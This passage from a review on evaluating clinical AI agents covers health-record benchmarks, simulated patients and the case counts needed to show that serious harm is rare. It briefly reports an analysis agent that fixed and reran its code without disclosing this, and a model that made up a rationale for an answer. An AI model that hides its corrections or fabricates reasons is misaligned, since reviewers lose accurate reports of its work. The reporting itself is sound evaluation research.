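Evaluators also have to decide how to score an agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Chen and colleagues took 150 first errors that physicians had rated, stopped each trajectory at the error, and had the same system continue after different kinds of feedback. The system resolved 24.8% of the errors after a bare rejection and 73.6% after an explanation with the corrected action. But a new potentially unsafe element appeared within the next two stages in 30.2% of the cases with an explanation and 19.7% of those with a bare rejection. A recovery score should therefore also cover what the agent does after the correction.

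Agents also often fail to confirm that an action took effect. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 for keeping the workflow in order, which includes recovering from failed steps, but 0.46 for verifying important conditions and the results of its actions.

### MedAgentBench

*MedAgentBench* (2025), from Stanford, tests agents in a simulated health record system. It contains 100 patient profiles and 300 clinician-written tasks, such as retrieving a result or ordering a potassium supplement. The agent has one attempt at each task, with at most eight rounds of requests.

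Scores have risen fast. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best of the first 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks and the worst completed 4%. In July 2026, Chen, Qi and colleagues reported in *Cura 1T* that their company's own model scored 94.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 93.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.3% and GPT-5.5 89.4%. The software around a model also affects its score. *Medmarks* (2026) cites a follow-up in which a memory component raised GPT-4.1 from 91% to 98%.

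The company built Cura 1T on an existing model, Kimi-K2.6, whose main weakness was writing to the record. Kimi-K2.6 often chose the right clinical action but sent a request with a missing field or a wrong code, which the system rejected. Rejected orders can delay care, but they are visible. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), another test of record queries, classifies errors that are harder to see, such as linking data to the wrong patient or hospital visit, or leaving out a required result that the agent had already read.

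A score of 94% on MedAgentBench does not establish that the agent's steps were acceptable. The benchmark compares answers with a reference and applies rules to the orders that agents submit. Ghafouri altered 38 trajectories by deleting the laboratory check that should come before an order, and the benchmark's own grader still passed all of them. In this respect, MedAgentBench is a form of output review that counts orders as outputs.

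Agents also do much worse on harder tasks. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which adds medical images and free text, reports a success rate of 57.3% for its best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5.

### MIRA

The agent MIRA, which Ferber and colleagues built on GPT-4o, handles whole emergency cases. Its 11 tools offer more than 85,000 options in total. The researchers tested it on 574 cases from real hospital records, and it reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of them. On a subset of 311 cases, MIRA was right in 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians using the same test system.

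Ferber and colleagues also examined the steps MIRA took. It requested a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, while the physicians did so in 87.8%. It ordered 51.1% of the blood tests that the hospital had run, while the physicians ordered 28.3%. These figures show that MIRA did not guess from the patient's story alone. However, they measure how closely it matched past care, and some of the hospital's tests may have been unnecessary.

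In a separate experiment, a modified MIRA decided whether to admit patients with pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The researchers constructed 80 cases and based the right answers on two scores that doctors use for this decision. They gave MIRA the data underlying the scores but not the scores themselves.

| | Needed admission | MIRA admitted | Could go home | MIRA admitted anyway |
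|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |

MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission. An agent that admitted everyone would have done the same, so the last column shows how often MIRA correctly sent patients home. It did so for 86% of the pneumonia patients and 70% of the embolism patients who could go home. Its errors were unnecessary admissions, which are safer than wrongful discharges but use up beds and carry their own risks. Only 38 patients needed admission, so the test could easily have missed an occasional dangerous discharge.

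Newer models have improved the agent's diagnoses overall, but pneumonia remains difficult. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a later version, MIRA-v2, on 546 admissions with 12 diseases. With Claude Sonnet 5, it correctly diagnosed 91.7% of all cases and 84.0% of embolisms, but only 53.3% of pneumonias. There were only 15 embolism and 21 pneumonia cases, and these figures cover diagnosis, not admission.

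MIRA's design also prevents some failures. Its tools accept only valid options, so it cannot send the malformed codes that caused trouble in MedAgentBench.

### Sound plans, faulty code

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives reviewers a reason to read an agent's full log rather than only its plan, even when they have little time. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude analyse data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent first wrote a statistical plan and then carried it out.

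All nine plans identified the right statistical framework, but much of the code was wrong. In two of the agent's three modes, all six runs made the same mistake at the boundary of the group, which dropped 184 eyes from the first analysis. Two of the best plans led to the worst results. In one run, the plan called for visual acuity as a continuous measure, but the code treated it as categories and crashed. The agent corrected the code and reran it without disclosing this. In the other, the code included a variable the plan excluded, which changed the main result from 1.43 to 1.33.

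Nine plans are too few to show how often this happens, and analysing data is different from treating patients. But a renewal agent could fail in the same way, by planning to check the latest creatinine result and then requesting an older one. Repeating the test might not expose the mistake, since six runs gave the same wrong number of eyes. A published analysis is not always a safe reference either. Wu and colleagues later found that the original study's model had not accounted for patients who contributed more than one eye, a flaw the agents had reproduced.

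### What the agent never looked for

A log records only what the agent did, so it omits any important fact the agent never looked up. Evaluators can list required look-ups, just as a rubric can list required questions, and fail any renewal made without a creatinine result. They can also compare the log with the patient's full record, as Ghafouri's checker does.

A look-up can also fail without anyone noticing. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) had agents search synthetic charts and decide whether the evidence supported a claim, for example that a patient received a vaccine at the last completed visit. The record standard marks such a visit as "finished", so a search for "completed" can return nothing. The agent may then answer "insufficient evidence" without having opened the relevant records, and for some charts that answer is still correct.

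To prevent this, the researchers gave full credit only if the agent cited the right records and, where the task required it, the log showed a complete search. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna about the word "finished" raised its full-credit rate from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on charts that actually lacked evidence, its share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Failed searches had apparently hidden errors in how the model interpreted the records.

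These checks cover only facts that are in the record, so they would not have revealed the man's black stools.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its action, even though it looks like the most informative part of a log. Gu (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 made up a rationale when it had to explain an answer to a question about an image it didn't have. In Ghafouri's experiment, the agent's reasoning did not help the judges overall and made them worse at catching misreported values.

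Evaluators can instead change the evidence and run the case again. Bao and colleagues did this with Decision2Care, an agent that gives a probability for each option at every step instead of writing an explanation. When they removed the results for lipase and amylase, two blood tests used to diagnose pancreatitis, its accuracy on pancreatitis cases fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. Such tests are quick because Decision2Care needs about two seconds per case, compared with more than 90 seconds for MIRA-v2.

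An evaluator could test the blood-thinner agent in a similar way by changing the 82-year-old woman's creatinine from 1.1 to 1.6 and leaving everything else the same. If the agent still renewed the full dose, it would not be using the result properly, regardless of its explanation. A language model's output can vary between runs, so the evaluator would have to repeat both versions several times. This method shows which facts affect a decision, but a clinician still has to judge whether those facts should affect it.

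### Colleagues, delays and missing results

Test record systems leave out parts of clinical work. According to Ghafouri, MedAgentBench's server acknowledges orders without saving them, so an agent cannot check that its order is in the record. Ferber and colleagues excluded cases that lacked a history, an examination, blood tests or essential imaging, which was reasonable because nobody could fairly grade a diagnosis without that information. But results are often missing in practice, and a safe agent has to recognise when a missing result means it should escalate.

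Researchers have started to add such complications. *EnvOS* (2026) tests whether an agent booking a clinic appointment acts on the current value after an entry in the record changes. It does not require the agent to reread the source, because the agent may have received the new value another way. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated hospital that includes bed availability, staff workload and equipment status.

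Evaluators of a renewal agent could delay or delete the creatinine result, or add a pharmacist's note that contradicts the medication list, and then count how often the agent escalates. This would test only the complications the evaluators had thought of.

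## What simulated patients can and cannot show

An agent that interviews patients relies on their answers as well as their records. Evaluators usually test the interviewing on simulated patients, so a good score supports a claim of safety only if the third premise holds and the simulated patients behave like real ones. They must sometimes leave things out, just as the 81-year-old woman didn't mention her ibuprofen and the 72-year-old man didn't mention his black stools.

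### Building a simulated patient

A language model that plays a patient works from written instructions, which usually have three parts. A case file lists the facts, such as age, symptoms, past illnesses and medicines. A persona describes how the patient talks and behaves. Disclosure rules specify which facts the patient volunteers and which the patient reveals only when asked. For example, the model playing the woman on apixaban might be told to complain about her knee at once but to mention ibuprofen only if the agent asks about painkillers.

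*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses 320 simulated patients to test models that explain hospital discharge instructions. Each patient's case file comes from a real, de-identified hospital record. Each patient also has one of five personalities (neutral, anxious, distrustful, conscientious or inclined to play things down), an education level, high or low health literacy, and a poor, partial or accurate memory of past illnesses. A second model monitors the conversation, corrects the simulated patient when it drifts from its role, and discards the worst replies.

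A model told to act forgetful or confused may also invent symptoms. An agent that follows up an invented symptom could then unfairly fail the case. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) found invented symptoms in 24.2% of unchecked responses. Its system splits each reply into single medical claims and compares them with the patient's record and a large medical vocabulary. If the record lists a blood pressure drug but no diabetes, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes, but a reply that mentions a diabetes pill goes back for rewriting. Checking replies this way reduced the rate to 6.7%.

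Such checks keep the patient's facts consistent, but they cannot show that the disclosure rules are realistic. If the evaluator decides that the woman will mention ibuprofen whenever anybody asks about new medicines, every agent that asks this standard question will learn about it, and the test will record a success that depends on one line of the evaluator's instructions.

### Human actors

Medical schools have long examined students using actors who play patients, in a format called the objective structured clinical examination. Google has used this format to test AMIE, a medical AI system that interviews patients. Earlier studies used text chat. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version that can see and hear the patient over a video call.

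Fifteen professional actors performed 100 scenarios with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text, and with ten primary care physicians by video. Twenty other physicians graded the consultations. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of the video cases, compared with 77% for the physicians, and earned 83% of the points on checklists written for each case, compared with 68%. The widest gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians kept to their habits from in-person visits and asked questions instead of guiding an examination by video.

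Actors can test things that a written simulation leaves out, because they pause, speak in a strained voice and sometimes do the wrong thing. In one consultation, an actor moved the left knee instead of the right and AMIE did not notice. Google's automated tests with simulated patients could not have exposed that error in the same way, because they replaced physical signs with captions. One caption stated that the patient presses on the lower right abdomen and winces, and a system can respond well to that text without being able to see a wince.

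Actors cannot imitate some physical signs. Nagda and colleagues tested part of AMIE's perception separately with audio and video clips, and it scored 3% on nystagmus (involuntary eye movements) and 24% on tremor. The actor study also left out children, hospital inpatients, skin conditions and examinations that would invade privacy.

The actors in these studies are also not ill, and they are trained to perform a scenario the same way each time. Standardising the performance makes comparisons fair but removes some of the variation that premise 3 is about. An actor playing the man with black stools knows that the stools are in the script, while a real patient may not have connected them with his medicine.

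### What simulation does well

Simulation lets evaluators repeatedly test emergencies that are rare in practice. For example, the woman on apixaban could mention in passing that she fell and hit her head yesterday, which can mean bleeding in the brain. A clinic might wait months for a renewal request like that. An evaluator can run it 500 times with different wording, and no patient is harmed if the agent renews the prescription without addressing the fall.

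Simulation also makes versions of an agent easy to compare, because every version can be tested on the same simulated patients. AMIE has one component that talks and another that plans the consultation in the background. Over 20 simulated scenarios, the full system scored 87% and the talking component alone scored 71%. Comparing them on real patients would have meant giving some patients a version the developers expected to be worse.

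Some skills can be tested only in conversation. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, had models question simulated patients and choose a hospital department after each answer. With a list of 45 departments, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 65.8% before it asked anything to 73.1% after five questions. The accuracy of the older DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 62.1% to 40.6%. A test with fixed written cases would have rated the two models as fairly similar and missed that DeepSeek-V2.5 became less accurate as it received more information.

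Evaluators can usually learn more from an agent's failures in simulation than from its successes. If the agent renews apixaban after a simulated patient has plainly described a head injury, it is unsafe, and no trial with real people is needed to establish that. Escalating the case shows only that the agent can handle a plain description, which many patients will not give. Jang and colleagues therefore call their benchmark a screening step. They consider a model with a good score ready for tests with humans, but not for educating patients.

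### People did worse than the models they used

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran the same test with people and with simulated users, so their study is unusually direct evidence on the third premise. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

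Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

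The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenarios and answered alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models. People using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

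Some users did not give the model all the information it needed. During the conversations, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 65.7% (GPT-4o) to 73.2% (Command R+) of cases, well below the rate when the models were tested alone. Of the 30 transcripts the researchers examined, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

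Omitting a small detail could change the advice a person received. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, the signs of a bleed around the brain. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but it told the other to lie down in a dark room.

More information was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. The models named a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations or more, but people included one in their final answers only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

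### The same test with simulated users

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They adapted methods from earlier simulations, including AgentClinic, a benchmark in which models question simulated patients. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and add no symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times on each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

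| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models were no less accurate at choosing the level of care when they talked with a simulated user than when they worked without one. When they talked with real people, accuracy was at least 12 percentage points lower. A likely reason is that GPT-4o, which played the simulated user, keeps what it learned in training even when instructed to have no medical knowledge, so it can still tell which symptoms to mention and which advice to believe.

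The simulated users also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose wrongly. Simulating more users would therefore have added little information.

Besides being too easy, the simulation was a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. For GPT-4o, when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for the level of care, people scored about 3 points higher on average. The figures for the other two models were similar or lower. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores showed no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on ten scenarios, but they do not support using such simulated users to predict human results. Examination questions were no better a guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions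 about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20%.

The participants were not ill either. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The size of the gap may also be out of date, because the models are from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people who use them will do better.

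The study is also about advice, whereas a renewal agent leads the interview and makes the decision. It can recover some of what people leave out by asking good questions, and it can refuse a renewal without the patient having to pick the right answer from a list. But when it tells a patient to stop taking ibuprofen or go to hospital, the patient still has to understand and believe it.

### Patients who forget, ramble and hold back

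Developers can try to make simulated patients more difficult. Mansouri and colleagues argue that the patients in AgentClinic and similar tests are idealised, because they give accurate, complete and orderly histories as soon as the agent asks. VeriSim adds six kinds of difficulty: poor memory, low health literacy, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance to admit things that carry a stigma, and fixed ideas from the internet. Evaluators can set each from 0 to 4.

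Seven models were tested on 300 cases, first with ideal patients and then with patients who had two difficulties each, at levels 1 to 3. Every model was less accurate with the second group. The best, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5% correct diagnoses to 69.2%, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Conversations also became 34% to 55% longer. Extra training on medical texts made little difference to the drop in accuracy.

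In 43.6% of the failures, the patient's irrelevant talk misled the model. For instance, a patient with pneumonia might ramble about a family trip and lead the model to suspect a tropical infection. In another 38.2%, the model did not clarify a vague phrase such as "sugar problems". In the rest, the model made a diagnosis too early, often because the patient was withholding information. An agent could avoid many of these failures by asking one more question, so a test like this is useful to developers even if its patients are not entirely realistic.

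The losses of 15 to 25 percentage points depend on how much difficulty the researchers added, so they do not predict the losses in a clinic. With one difficulty per patient, the loss was 9.7 points. The researchers used two because they judged that one understated a realistic encounter, but they did not measure how many difficulties a typical patient brings. All seven models were also older open-weight ones, and today's best models may do better.

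*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared messages from simulated patients with depression to messages from human conversations. The simulations used seven models and two ways of instructing them. The human messages averaged 18 words, while the simulated patients' messages averaged between 64 and 319 words, depending on the set-up. An agent would therefore get several times as much text from a simulated patient for each question it asked.

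The simulated patients also got better too quickly. Over 40% of the humans were still stuck on their problems after 16 turns, while the simulated patients began moving on from theirs by about the third turn. By the fourth, positive messages were replacing negative ones. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Naous and others showing that over-cooperative simulated users can inflate a system's score. A counselling agent might get credit for progress that the simulated patient would have made with any counsellor.

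Larger models were not reliably more realistic, and how the researchers instructed a model generally mattered more than which model they used. Some of these faults may therefore be fixable. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, gave ten models the doctor's side of 21 consultations about breathing problems and compared their replies with those of human actors. The actors averaged 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o (11.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) came close, but Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7.

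But all ten models used fewer hesitations and fillers than the actors and kept closer to the question. Keeping closer to the question could matter for safety, because patients who wander off it sometimes mention something that nobody thought to ask about. A simulated patient who never wanders gives the agent less irrelevant material to deal with, but also less useful information that it didn't ask for, so it is hard to say in advance whether the test is too easy or too hard.

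### When different simulators agree

Some evidence suggests that results do not depend on the choice of simulator. In their outpatient referral study, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the patient, then repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek-Chat. The tested models improved or declined over the conversation in much the same way with both. This is encouraging for a developer choosing between two versions of an agent, because the comparison may hold even if neither simulator is very realistic.

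It is weaker evidence about real patients, because both simulated patients were language models working from the same medical records and could share faults, such as telling the agent too much. Liu and colleagues also checked several simulators against humans and found GPT-4o the closest match. However, the humans were three physicians playing patients. Unlike many patients, physicians know which symptoms matter.

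Two emergency physicians tested DischargeBench by talking to 48 of its simulated patients and rating how well each one portrayed its assigned personality, education, health literacy, memory and medical history. On every criterion, they agreed or strongly agreed that the portrayal was adequate in at least 91% of ratings. This is good evidence that the simulated patients follow their instructions, but not that the mix of personas matches the people who leave a hospital, or that real people with those traits would understand as much or as little as the simulated patients do.

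That limit affects the benchmark's most interesting result, which is that all eight models did worst with distrustful patients. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered about 70% of the topics it should have explained, weighted by importance, and its simulated patients scored 0.72 out of 1 on questions about their own care. That score was 0.80 for neutral patients and 0.53 for distrustful ones, mainly because the distrustful patients could not restate their diagnosis. A real patient who distrusts the hospital may remember the diagnosis but not believe it. The low score could reflect a true weakness in the models or just the way Llama-3.3-70B, which played the patients, acts out distrust. Jang and colleagues say that they have not yet validated the benchmark against real conversations.

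### A simulator is valid for particular questions

Simulation is more mature in diabetes research. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and an "artificial pancreas" adjusts the dose automatically using a glucose sensor and a pump. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built the UVA/Padova simulator to test the software that controls these devices. It uses equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin, and has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of such software.

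The FDA accepted simulation in place of animal tests, not tests on patients, for deciding whether control software was ready for people. The review *Diabetes Technology* likewise warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in the body, but says that simulation can test extreme situations, check that the software is stable and rule out poor options. A simulated day takes less than two seconds. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains that simulation can also cover rare but dangerous events that researchers could not ethically or practically test in people, such as a sensor that stops sending data or a meal that the patient forgot to announce.

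Even for this purpose, the simulator had gaps that its developers had to close one at a time:

- The 2008 version underestimated low blood sugar, a dangerous effect of too much insulin. The developers changed the model in 2013 to correct this, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*.
- Neither of those versions captured how the body's response to insulin changes during the day. The same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner until the 2017 version, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports.
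- *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator did not model physical activity, so its authors turned to a different one to test insulin dosing around exercise.

A developer who used the 2008 version to show that an insulin pump rarely caused low blood sugar would have relied on the simulator for something it got wrong. The same version could still have exposed software that became unstable after a large meal. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* calls the situations that a version covers its "domain of validity" and says that the later changes extended this domain from single meals to several.

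Claims based on simulated conversations need the same kind of limit. VeriSim's checks support using it to test whether an agent copes with a confused account of known facts, and DischargeBench's physician ratings support using it to test how models respond to different personas. Neither supports a claim about how often patients on apixaban fail to mention bleeding. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, a review of AI systems that simulate the course of disease, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) also argue that stronger claims require stronger evidence. They warn that realistic generation makes it easier to produce simulations that look plausible but are clinically wrong. Similarly, a simulated conversation can read well and still contain far more information than a patient would have given.

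Simulated patient conversations are also harder to check than simulated glucose levels. A blood test can check a simulator's glucose prediction, but no known equation predicts, for example, whether an 81-year-old will think of ibuprofen as a medicine.

### Checking a simulator against real conversations

To check a simulator for the renewal agent, researchers would start with recordings of real renewal interviews, made with the patients' consent in the kind of clinic where the agent will work. They would also need another source for the facts, because a recording does not show what the patient left out. For example, a pharmacist could visit the patients afterwards, look through their medicines and ask carefully about bleeding.

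The designers would then build a simulated patient for each real one from these facts, without seeing the recorded answers, because they could otherwise copy them and make the comparison meaningless. They could adjust the disclosure rules using half of the cases and keep the other half for the final check.

The most useful comparison would be how often simulated and real patients disclose each fact. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients renewing apixaban also take ibuprofen. When the agent asks about new medicines, 35% of the real patients taking ibuprofen mention it, but 90% of the simulated ones do. In a test with 2,000 simulated requests, 200 patients would be taking ibuprofen and the agent would miss 20 of them. The same agent asking the same question would miss 130 among 2,000 real patients.

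Researchers could ask a simulated patient the same questions a real patient was asked and compare their replies turn by turn, as Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did. This comparison is fair until the replies diverge. If the simulated patient mentions a fall that the real one did not, the next recorded question will ignore it. The agent therefore also has to interview simulated patients freely. Researchers need to check the simulator's range of behaviour too, as in *PSI-Bench*, because it can match the average patient without ever producing the silent or muddled patients who come to harm.

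Finally, researchers should test the same agent with both real people and their simulated counterparts to see whether it fails on the same cases. Bean and colleagues made this comparison with volunteers and found that their simulated users did not match them. A simulator could also be good enough for one purpose but not another. For example, it could rank two versions of the agent correctly while underestimating how often both miss ibuprofen. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison for a new group of patients or a new model behind the simulator.

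Privacy makes recordings of real patients hard to obtain. Hoang and colleagues used acted and crowd-sourced conversations for this reason, and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues used actors, so both studies compared one imitation of patients with another. Tests with members of the public are a partial substitute and can be cheap. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

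## How many cases it takes to show that serious harm is rare

A test can miss rare harms even if the simulator is perfectly realistic. Suppose that none of the blood-thinner agent's decisions in its 2,000 simulated requests would have led to a fatal bleed. An agent that causes one fatal bleed in every 5,000 renewals would still get this result about two times in three. The fourth premise, that there were enough cases to reveal rare serious harm, is therefore false for this test.

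### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent causes serious harm in any one case. The chance that a case passes without harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n separate cases all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

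p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate of serious harm were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests with n cases would find none. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound, and the formula is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their first series of keyhole operations. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

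| Cases with no serious harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row corresponds to the 100 patients who chatted with Google's AMIE without a safety stop in Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues' *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). The next two rows match the first two phases of Utah's pilot, as Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes them. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. But 250 or 1,000 cases are too few to support a developer's claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

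A small test can find no risky answers even when they are not rare. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking gave no risky answers out of 24. The exact formula, which is more accurate than the rule of three for so few answers, gives an upper bound of about 12% on the rate of risky answers.

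The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to each group of patients separately. If only 100 of the 2,000 simulated requests came from patients over 80 with failing kidneys, the bound for those patients is 3%, compared with 0.15% for the whole test.

### Harms that nobody finds

The calculation assumes that evaluators find every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a study with "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. Evaluators could miss a patient who bleeds several weeks after a prescription renewal and goes to a hospital that has no contact with the agent's developer.

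Official reports are a poor substitute for following patients up. According to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, they leave out more than 95% of the adverse events documented in US medical records. If reports missed the same share of the harms caused by the agent, 30,000 renewals with no reported harm would be no stronger evidence of safety than about 1,500 renewals in which careful follow-up found no harm.

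Checking a sample of the agent's decisions also takes longer than it might seem. Suppose that 1 renewal in 1,000 contains a harmful error, physicians review 10% of renewals, and they catch 80% of the harmful errors they review. The chance that any given renewal leads to a caught error is

0.001 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500

On average, reviewers would catch the first error after 12,500 renewals, by which time the agent would have made about 12 errors. There is a 5% chance that they would still have caught none after 37,000 renewals. If reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of the errors in the renewals they checked, as physicians did with AI-drafted messages, catching the first would take 30,000 to 40,000 renewals on average.

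### Comparing the agent with usual care

Some patients on anticoagulants bleed even with correct care, so a large enough study will always include some bleeds. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, had the same problem. If none of its 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But a few cases were expected even without the drug, so the study added a comparison group.

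For the agent, the equivalent is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new option is worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. If researchers randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care, the number they need in each arm is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(z_α + z_β)² / d²

Here p is the rate of serious harm, which the formula assumes is the same in both arms, and d is the largest increase in that rate the researchers would accept. z_α depends on the risk of passing an agent that increases the rate by d, and is 1.96 for a risk of 2.5%. z_β depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of passing an agent that is as safe as usual care, and is 1.28 for a power of 90%.

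Suppose that 1% of patients suffer a major bleed during the trial and the researchers would accept an increase of half a percentage point. Then

n = 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.005² ≈ 8,300

The trial needs about 8,300 patients in each arm, or 16,600 in total. Even then, the margin would allow major bleeds to rise by half, from 1% to 1.5%. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of patients. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the formula gives about 84,000 patients per arm if the margin again allows a rise of half. The formula is less accurate for such rare events, and *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* says it assumes rates well away from 0% and 100%.

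Researchers can make a trial smaller by choosing a wider margin, but a margin that suits common outcomes may be far too wide for serious harm. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among 58 trials that used this kind of difference. With that margin, the formula gives a sample size of only 33 patients per arm, but an agent that raised the rate of major bleeds from 1% to almost 9% could pass the trial.

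The number of patients needed also depends on how good the agent really is. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to these trials, notes that planners usually assume the two treatments work equally well, and that a trial needs considerably fewer patients if the new treatment is slightly better. The trial would need about 5,500 patients per arm if the agent cut major bleeds from 1% to 0.9%, but about 13,600 per arm if it raised them to 1.1%, which is still within the margin.

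The MASAI trial in Sweden, for example, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Its main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (epocrates, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

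The trial's margin allowed an increase of 20%, or a ratio of 1.20. The trial therefore passed only narrowly, although it included 105,915 women and the AI group had fewer interval cancers. If the researchers had assumed that the two methods were equally good and aimed for 90% power, they would have needed about 300,000 women per arm under the formula.

### One fault can harm many patients

All these calculations treat cases as independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Test cases are rarely independent. If evaluators write 80 patient scripts and run 25 reworded versions of each, they have 2,000 conversations, but an agent that handles one version of a script well will probably handle the other 24 well too.

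Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives an example with groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, which makes the design effect 3.4. Dividing 2,000 by 3.4 gives the equivalent of about 590 independent cases, which raises the upper bound from 0.15% to about 0.5%. This division is only a rough approximation. If all the versions of each script gave identical results, the 2,000 conversations would be equivalent to only 80 independent cases.

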